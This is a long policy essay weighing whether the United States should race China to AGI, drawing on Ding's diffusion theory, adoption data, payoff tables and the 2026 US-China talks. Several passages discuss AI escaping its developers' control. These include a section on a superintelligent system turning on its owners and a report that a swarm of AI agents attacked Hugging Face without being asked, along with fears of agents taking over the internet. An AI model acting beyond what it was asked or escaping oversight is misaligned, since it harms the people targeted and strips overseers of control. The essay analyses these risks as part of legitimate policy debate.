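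Economic historians disagree about whether British growth was broad enough to fit this account. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley attributed most of the productivity gains to cotton, iron and a few other industries, which would suit the leading-sector account better. Peter Temin objected in 1997 that Britain kept exporting many other manufactured goods, and could hardly have done so if only a few industries were becoming more productive. Harley and Crafts replied with a model in which narrow growth produced similar exports. Robert Allen emphasizes demand for machines rather than the supply of skills, arguing that high wages and cheap coal gave British employers more reason than French ones to mechanize.

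Ding's second case is his best answer to people who equate inventing with winning. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, the most celebrated science-based industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and that machine tools let manufacturers of everything from sewing machines to bicycles make identical parts.

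The timing is a problem for this account, though. Stephen Broadberry, another economic historian, found that American manufacturing workers were about twice as productive as British ones both around 1870 and four decades later. He argues that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving its services. Machine tools may have helped American manufacturers keep their lead, but they can't explain gains in the rest of the economy. Abundant land and minerals also helped the United States, regardless of what its engineers did.

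The Japanese case is the most recent and the most disputed. Japanese companies led the world in several electronics industries in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because American universities trained far more software engineers, so that banks, shops and offices computerized faster, which led to the productivity boom of the 1990s.

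*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a book review roundtable in which the reviewers debate this explanation with Ding. David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and too little willingness to reform. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019, which Kang finds more telling than any difference in technology.

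Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger. He writes that in the early 1990s its GDP per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent. These two figures must be based on different exchange rates. Ding estimates that Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 percent of American GDP per person would make its economy only about 43 percent as large. The 71 percent figure reflects a very strong yen. Japan was therefore further from overtaking the United States than Ding suggests, and the collapse of its property and stock markets is another possible explanation for what followed.

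Even so, two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, find the case valuable because the leading-sector account predicted a change of leadership that did not happen. Ding also compares a wider group of countries and finds support for one step of his mechanism, the link between software engineering skills and computerization. His larger claim that diffusion decides which great power leads is based on only three historical cases, and in each, something besides engineering skill could have produced the result.

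### Why a megaproject would aim at the wrong target

An AGI megaproject would concentrate money, chips and a few hundred elite researchers on producing one very capable model. If Ding is right, hospitals, builders and small manufacturers would still have to work out how to use the model, and the project would have trained almost none of the people they needed.

A megaproject's methods could even slow adoption. A secret program would keep its best techniques from the companies that might apply them. Its priority orders for scarce equipment could also delay the data centers that serve ordinary customers.

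Ding wants the government to widen the pool of people with AI skills instead. He considers the workforce programs in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which also subsidizes American chip factories, the right kind of long-term investment, provided the government carries them out in full. He also wants Washington to keep admitting Chinese students because they add to the country's supply of AI engineers. He thinks the United States is well placed to win a contest over diffusion, but that its leaders are fixated on stopping advanced technology from leaking to China.

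Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $122 billion a year. A tenth of that budget would train about 1.2 million people a year if a practical course in applying AI cost a hypothetical $10,000 per person.

Drezner doubts that politicians would make such a trade. If power shifts decades after a technology appears, the official who pays for training will be long out of office when the benefits arrive. The beneficiaries are also scattered across the economy, as Ding acknowledges, while a program for one industry has the support of the few companies it helps. Drezner adds that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have found early signs, such as the number of patent fields that mention a technology. This objection is now much weaker for AI, because people already use it for programming, customer service,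 factory inspection and protein design.

Frontier development also matters under diffusion theory, because someone has to build a technology before anyone can spread it. Companies that sell access to their best models advance both development and diffusion. But according to the theory, building the first working model doesn't decide the competition.

### When a weaker model does more

Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and country A has the better model. All the numbers are invented.

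| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in output where people use the model | 30% | 15% |
| Share of the economy that uses it | 10% | 40% |
| Increase in total output | 3% | 6% |

The last row is the product of the first two. Country B gains twice as much with a model half as useful, because it uses the model in four times as much of its economy. B gains more whenever its advantage in adoption is larger than A's advantage in quality.

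Country A would overtake B if it spread its model to more than 20 percent of its economy, or if the model improved enough to raise output by more than 60 percent in the tenth of the economy that uses it. If B's model made too many mistakes to be useful in half the places where B had installed it, B's gain would fall to 3 percent and its advantage would disappear.

The same example can show how long a lead must be to outweigh an advantage in adoption. If the benefit of the best available model doubles every year, country B's model is one year behind A's, and B's fourfold advantage in adoption could make up for a lag of up to two years. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months. With that lag, a country would need only about 1.5 times as much adoption as the leader to get the same benefit.

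The diffusion argument does not apply if the most important use of AI is a narrow one. A model that could disable an enemy's air defenses would not have to spread to 40 percent of the economy, because one military unit could use it. The armed forces would still have to build the model into their equipment and plans, which is a smaller diffusion problem.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that most assessments overrate China because they concentrate on its ability to produce new inventions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) defines diffusion capacity as a state's ability to spread and adopt existing innovations. A country has a diffusion deficit if this ability lags well behind its ability to innovate. Ding's historical example is the Soviet Union, which launched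 the first satellite but was slow to bring new methods into its ordinary factories.

Ding's evidence on China predates chatbots. A United Nations index of access to computers and the internet, and of skill in using them, ranked China 80th in the world in 2017 and the United States 16th. Chinese companies were also slower to adopt cloud computing. To measure AI skills, Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published in a leading AI venue, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

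Counting universities is a clever way to measure the breadth of training, which a ranking of the top laboratories would miss. But a Chinese university can teach thousands of competent AI engineers without publishing at an elite American conference, so the count probably makes China's deficit look larger than it is.

China may also have become better at diffusing technology. The Sinica podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* asked Ding whether powerful technology companies and enthusiasm for open source were closing its diffusion gap. AI Plus is a diffusion policy almost by definition, and price wars have made AI cheap for any Chinese business to try.

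### Adoption in the two countries

An August 2025 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that more than half of working-age Americans used generative AI. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 602 million Chinese users that December, up from 249 million a year earlier. Microsoft has published estimates for both countries. The US Census Bureau and China's industry ministry each publish their own figures for businesses, and the International Federation of Robotics tracks factory robots.

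| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI users, national surveys | 54.6% of people aged 18 to 64 (August 2025) | 42.8% of the population (December 2025) |
| Working-age users, Microsoft (second half of 2025) | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| Businesses using AI | About 18% of all companies (end of 2025) | More than 30% of larger manufacturers (2025) |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 |

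The United States leads on both measures of personal use, but by less than the table suggests. The Chinese survey figure includes children and the elderly, who use AI less. Microsoft uses data on its own products and adjusts for how few Chinese people use them, so it could easily miss users of Doubao or Qwen.

The business figures don't show which country is ahead, because the Census Bureau includes companies with a handful of employees, while the Chinese ministry counts only larger manufacturers. China leads in robots mostly because it has about eight times as many factory workers as the United States. Per worker, the two countries installed robots at about the same rate. Many of those robots also use little AI.

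Victor Seow, a Harvard historian who took part in the roundtable, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. The question matters especially for AI Plus, because a local official who must report progress toward its adoption targets can count a phone with an AI assistant that its owner never opens. Ding's theory is about changes in how people work, which none of these measures captures well. A student who asks a chatbot for a recipe and an engineer who uses one to redesign a production line both count as users.

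The figures are mildly reassuring for Washington, but the trend is worrying because the number of Chinese users more than doubled in a year. The Wire China introduced its interview with Ding by citing his claim that the United States is better at diffusing key technologies. If that stops being true, his theory becomes a reason for alarm, because China could gain more from AI without ever having the best model. A megaproject to build a better American model would do little to prevent this.

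### The objection from automated research

The best reason to think that Ding's cases don't carry over to AI is that AI might invent better forms of AI, whereas electricity transformed factories but did not invent better forms of electricity. Wei and Solingen raise a version of this point when they ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread.

AI research is among the easiest kinds of work in which to use AI. The developer already has the model, employs people who know how to use it, and can test many results on its own computers within hours, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganize. If AI speeds up this research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up again. A small lead could then become a large one while other industries were still adopting earlier models.

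In the earlier example, the benefit of the best model doubled with each year of ordinary progress, and country B's wider adoption could make up for a two-year lag. Suppose A is six months ahead when it reaches a point where AI makes its research four times as fast. By the time B reaches the same point, A will have made two more years' worth of ordinary progress. A's model will then be four times as useful as B's, which exactly cancels B's advantage in adoption. If the speed-up is any greater, A benefits more than B, even though A uses AI in only a tenth of its economy.

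Very capable AI could also weaken the link between engineers and diffusion. A small company that can't hire a software engineer might get an AI agent to install an AI system, connect it to the company's records and train the staff. Broad engineering skills would then matter less, and the country with the best agents might also spread AI fastest. Finally, the leader could use its advantage for weapons or cyberattacks, which Ding said were outside the main scope of his testimony.

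Defenders of Ding's view can answer that some delays have nothing to do with intelligence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but expect human and organizational change to set the pace of that transformation. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. This answers the claim that the leader would quickly become richer, but it is a weaker answer to the fear of a new weapon, because a government that thought it was losing a war would not wait for the usual approvals.

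### Whether automated research has arrived

Evidence of faster progress appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

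Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, or that AI caused the change. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in a response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that pretraining loss leaves out this stage. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability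 indexes don't show the same break in the trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing out a longer answer.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the fall in loss. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. OpenAI's president had described the model the company finished around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the steep decline is partly a one-time catch-up and should slow down.

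There is a similar dispute about capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures from around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth measure, based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the speed of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, perhaps simply because they adopted reasoning training at different times, whereas a feedback loop should produce repeated accelerations.

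Google DeepMind has given evidence for both sides. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But by late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

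Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. That help would be useful, but it would not make a six-month lead insurmountable.

Output at Anthropic suggests a larger effect. The company says its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, infers in METR's *Notes* that the tools make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because experiments still have to wait for chips. In February, Kwa published a simple model predicting that 99 percent of AI research and development would be automated in about 2032. On that timetable, ordinary adoption would matter a great deal for several years.

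Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. That result is from mid-2026, and agents may have improved on it since. Pretraining loss is also among the easiest research goals to check, so AI could help a great deal to lower it before becoming any good at choosing new research directions.

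This evidence shows that AI is helping its developers and that progress at OpenAI sped up in 2026, but not that a short lead has begun to grow by itself. If it had, followers should be falling further behind, but in December 2026 the best public Chinese models were still only months behind. Comparing public models could miss a growing lead, though, because a laboratory could use its strongest model for research long before releasing it.

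## Whether a mobilized rival would justify a race

Suppose Altman was right in 2017 and China is mobilized for AGI, meaning that its leaders want AGI, direct the work and have enough chips. Suppose also that AI takes over AI research, so that a short lead grows into dominance. Four of the five premises would then be true, and only the remedy premise, that the United States should race, would still need support.

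Katzke and Futerman argue that the first four premises undermine the fifth. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing need: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If both hold, an American project would face three dangers and would have to survive all of them before the United States could benefit from winning.

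### An attack before the finish

A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a nuclear-armed country without suffering retaliation. If Chinese leaders thought an American project was close to this, they would have good reason to stop it, perhaps by attacking data centers or chip factories. They would have to act before the system was finished, because a finished system could defeat them. Such an attack would risk a wider war, but Katzke and Futerman think leaders might gamble that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would not provoke full retaliation.

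Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, none satisfactory. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide the project, but its data centers, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

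Aschenbrenner could object to the first point. He thinks China does not yet take AGI seriously but will, so the United States could use the time before then to build a lead. However, an American crash program might prompt China to take AGI seriously sooner, especially if Congress debated the program's budget in public.

Better security does not solve the problem either. The lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the American model, but if security stops them, China's leaders lose an easy way to keep up and have more reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security on which only the top level can stop a determined, well-funded state. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at the second or third level, so theft was then the more likely outcome.

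A war could also start by mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no reliable way to measure AI, so each side might overestimate its chances of winning. Leaders who feared, even wrongly, that AI could find their submarines and mobile missile launchers might also be quick to fire in a crisis.

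The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race, because the winner could not neutralize its rival's nuclear weapons. An advocate of racing therefore cannot use this argument to dismiss the risk of war and still promise dominance.

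### Losing control, or winning it for too few people

The second danger is that the United States wins the race and then loses control of the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race increase this danger, though they do not estimate how likely it is in general. A system that could defeat every other military could also defeat the US military. The sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires would also leave researchers little time to check whether methods that controlled a weaker system still worked.

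Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how a race would also weaken safety research, using a simple model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. A developer's "safety range" is the most capable AI it can handle safely, and its "capability frontier" is the most capable AI it has built or deployed. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its safety range. Much safety research consists of tests that detect when a model is becoming dangerous, but these tests help only if the developer is willing to stop, and a race gives it a strong reason to continue.

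Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. If racing doubles the pace of development, they have half as much time.

Advocates of racing can reply that stronger models are better subjects for safety research and can help carry it out, so slowing AI would slow this research too. That is partly right, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that several of the dangers are political. A technically perfect control method would not stop a dictator from using AGI or the loser of a race from starting a war, and it would not help a legislature pass laws faster.

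The third danger would arise even if the system obeyed its owners. The few people controlling it, whether at a company or in a security agency, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the country had over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Since the usual reason for wanting to beat China is to protect democracy, such a victory could defeat the purpose of the race.

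Dividing control among Congress, the courts and several agencies would help, but a race would leave little time to design such checks, and secrecy would keep the public from judging them. Advocates could also argue that unchecked American rulers would be better than Chinese ones. This may be true, but they would then be giving up the claim that the race would protect democracy.

### Two payoff tables

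These dangers would not affect the decision if each country had to race regardless. Advocates often describe the situation this way, as a prisoner's dilemma. The first table shows the made-up scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the advocates' view, with the American score first in each cell.

| Each side prefers to race whatever the other does | China holds back | China races |
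|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing scores higher for each country whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race turn the situation into a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that nobody raced. The second table uses their scores, which are also only illustrative.

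| Each side prefers mutual restraint | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the United States does best by copying China. If China holds back, the United States scores 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore both be stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

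Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back gives the United States an average score of 10*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one-ninth, about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could rely on imperfect inspections.

The threshold is very sensitive to the scores, though. A country that held back alone might end up completely dominated, and a score of 0, just below the 1 for a two-sided race, seems too mild for that. If holding back alone scored −20, the United States would need to be about 72 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a two-sided race would be nearly as disastrous. If the race scored −15, the threshold would fall to about 38 percent. Their case for imperfect inspections thus depends on how much worse it is to be left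 behind than to race together.

### How the portrayal of China affects the choice

Someone who believes China is already racing will favor an American race on either table, because for them *p* is close to zero. Someone who thinks Chinese leaders are undecided will see more room for restraint only on the second table.

The portrayal can also affect which scores a reader gives China. Suppose the United States prefers mutual restraint, but China wants to dominate the world and would race even if it were sure the United States would not. China's scores then come from the first table and America's from the second. China races and the best American response is to race too, so one ambitious government is enough to rule out restraint.

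Evidence of mobilization can't show which scores are right for China. A government would collect chips and researchers whether it wanted to dominate others or feared being dominated. Its response to American restraint and its willingness to accept inspections would be more revealing.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how much the estimate of China matters. American leaders are about to build superintelligence and see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They see a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they hold back, and they consider either Chinese dominance or a Chinese loss of control as bad as losing control themselves. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, since 10 percent is less than 20.

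The same government would hold back if the chance that China would build it were 5 percent, or if a reliable agreement lowered the chance from 20 percent to 5. The decision changes at 10 percent, and a race would probably raise that threshold by making the American project hastier and adding a risk of war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang published his "AI War" advertisement. Weeks later he argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. They predicted that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

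The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalate to physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make this deterrent more stable, for example by building data centers far from cities and agreeing on how each side would escalate. They also wanted the United States to make more of its own chips and drones, so they still expected intense competition with China.

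Barnett and Scher examine a similar situation and doubt that it would be stable. Each country must be able to see and disrupt its rival's progress, so security at AI projects has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival government. Compared with an American national project, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as equally high but consider loss of control less likely, because AI would develop more slowly.

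Outsiders already have trouble seeing how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's pretraining began improving much faster around February 2026, but the public learned of this only when the company released its data in November. Chinese intelligence may have known sooner. But if AI improves itself inside existing data centers, satellite pictures of new construction will give little warning.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack, since a bid for sole control might look exactly like a company training its next commercial model. The threat of attack would work only if Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence could bring dominance. If they see AI as a technology like electricity, as Chan argues, they have little reason to bomb a data center, and an American government could race without much fear of sabotage. But in that case China would probably not be racing to superintelligence.

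A government megaproject would concentrate American chips and researchers, making the project easier to attack. China's AI chips, by contrast, are widely dispersed. Katzke and Futerman warn that strict security tends to cause such concentration, so measures that protect a project from spies could expose it to a single strike.

### Amodei's case for keeping a lead

The best argument for staying ahead of China comes from Amodei (2026), who thinks AI is moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on AI companies in September to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, he wrote, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

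Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order. AI companies would bring in outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where antitrust or other laws stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once.

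According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects the Chinese projects to take risks that American companies carefully avoid. Even if the projects kept control of their AI, he thinks China could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

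This approach differs from a race to dominance because the United States would use its lead to work on safety. It also accounts for the second danger Katzke and Futerman describe, losing control of AI systems. As Aschenbrenner also argued, a country that is well ahead has time to check its systems.

However, the lead may be too short for this purpose if Chinese companies keep their present pace. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average.

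Slowing down might shrink the lead less than this suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. If China lost half a month of progress for every month the United States gave up, a seven-month lead would allow a 14-month slowdown. The "half" is an invented figure, and the real one should be higher the more Chinese companies depend on imitation rather than their own research.

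The other way to gain time is to lengthen the lead. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power and should not squander it, so it wants tighter chip controls. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, challenges the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. It notes that Amodei had already published a version of the same two scenarios in January 2025. If the decisive period is longer, a policy that gains two years but drives China to build its own chip industry may be a mistake.

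### Bauschard's reply

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated." China could have the better factory robots while the United States had the better mathematician, and neither would dominate the other. A lead matters when it lets one country do something specific that the other can't resist. To turn a better model into military power, a country also needs minerals, factories, trained soldiers and supply lines.

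This is a good objection to the drone example, because drones have to be manufactured in large numbers, but it is weaker against cyberattacks, which need far less hardware. Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways Americans couldn't detect or repair.

The size of the lead matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might have to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate others. If so, a Chinese lead of a few months would be much less dangerous than Amodei fears, and a short American lead would be less valuable, except for the time it gives for safety work.

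Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This is not quite fair, since Amodei considers both that Chinese developers might lose control of their AI and that they might keep control and use it against democracies.

Bauschard's most serious objection is that a large American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were nearing AGI. Amodei wants to use the lead for safety, but he can't prove that to China, and a later American government might use it differently.

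Other critics think Amodei is too willing to slow down. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, states that objection. The objection would be strong against an unconditional pause, but Amodei's limit is meant to keep China from overtaking the United States. In November, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

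### Whether the portrayal makes itself true

Some critics worry that talk of a Chinese race could start one. If American officials say that China is racing and that the United States must win, Chinese leaders might fund a larger program because they conclude that Washington wants to dominate them. That program would then give American advocates of a race the evidence they had lacked.

In a trust dilemma, American speeches about a race can lead China to start racing. Suppose Chinese leaders will hold back if they think the chance of American restraint is above 50 percent. If the speeches lower their estimate from 60 percent to 40, China starts to race although its goals have not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because China would be racing anyway. Advocates who are convinced that China will race regardless can therefore consistently reject the criticism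 that such speeches provoke a race, but they need evidence for that conviction.

Governments respond to each other's declarations. Within months of the State Council's 2017 plan, an American article called for the United States to match China's "whole-of-nation push," and the NSCAI later cited China's ambition when it asked for billions of dollars.

It is harder to show that American words have changed Chinese policy. A month after the White House announced in July 2025 that it was racing for "global dominance", Beijing published AI Plus, whose main targets are for AI adoption. The Five-Year Plan that followed set no goal for general AI beyond exploring it. These documents do not suggest a strong reaction, although Chinese officials probably drafted much of AI Plus before July and could have responded in secret.

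China's clearest mobilization, the EUV project in Shenzhen, is more obviously explained by Chinese companies' inability to buy the machines than by American speeches. The recruitment drive behind the project began five years before the USCC called for an AGI program. Chinese officials' reported worry about Anthropic's Mythos was a response to what an American model could do. Chip controls and American technical progress explain these reactions at least as well as the speeches do.

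The causes overlap, however. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a narrative among American policymakers in which whoever reaches something like AGI wins, and traces the chip controls partly to the idea of governing AI through computing power. If the narrative made the controls easier to justify, it may have changed Chinese policy indirectly. In that case, changing the language while keeping the controls would do little to reassure Beijing.

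Chinese leaders may conclude from American companies' spending that the United States is racing, whatever its officials say. Rendall and colleagues, who think China does not yet seem bent on a race to superintelligence, therefore ask for more than softer language. They want the United States to make AI safer, both on its own and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race.

### The talks of 2026

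In the fall of 2026, the two governments explored whether restraint was possible. Early in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later, he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

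The proposal soon led to more definite steps. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for establishing an incident hotline with China. That month Bessent said the two governments had also set up a dialogue on "super intelligence," in which they could compare how they test advanced models before release. Neither side promised to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

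Trump and Xi then discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

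The talks show that alarming language about China does not prevent cooperation, and that Beijing will discuss superintelligence with a government that says it is racing. They are weak evidence that either country would give up a chance to be first. A hotline helps both sides avoid an accidental war even if they compete as hard as they can. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for decades.

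AI Impacts asks what prevents the heads of AI companies and China's leader from agreeing to a pause. After Shenzhen, a lack of contact is no longer a good answer. An agreement would need a definite limit, such as a cap on computing power for training, and a way for each side to detect cheating.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detecting a superintelligence project. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian equipment and the weapon is not part of the ordinary economy. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions because it would need enormous, distinctive data centers. Their argument is less convincing in 2026, when companies use much of the same equipment to train new models and serve customers. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, which could expose commercial or military secrets. Katzke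 and Futerman acknowledge that verification would also become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

Agreeing on terms would be just as difficult. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which help preserve the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. If Salib is right, chip controls are more useful to the United States as something it could offer to relax than as a permanent barrier. To make that offer, Washington would have to discuss the controls, and in September it kept them out of the talks.
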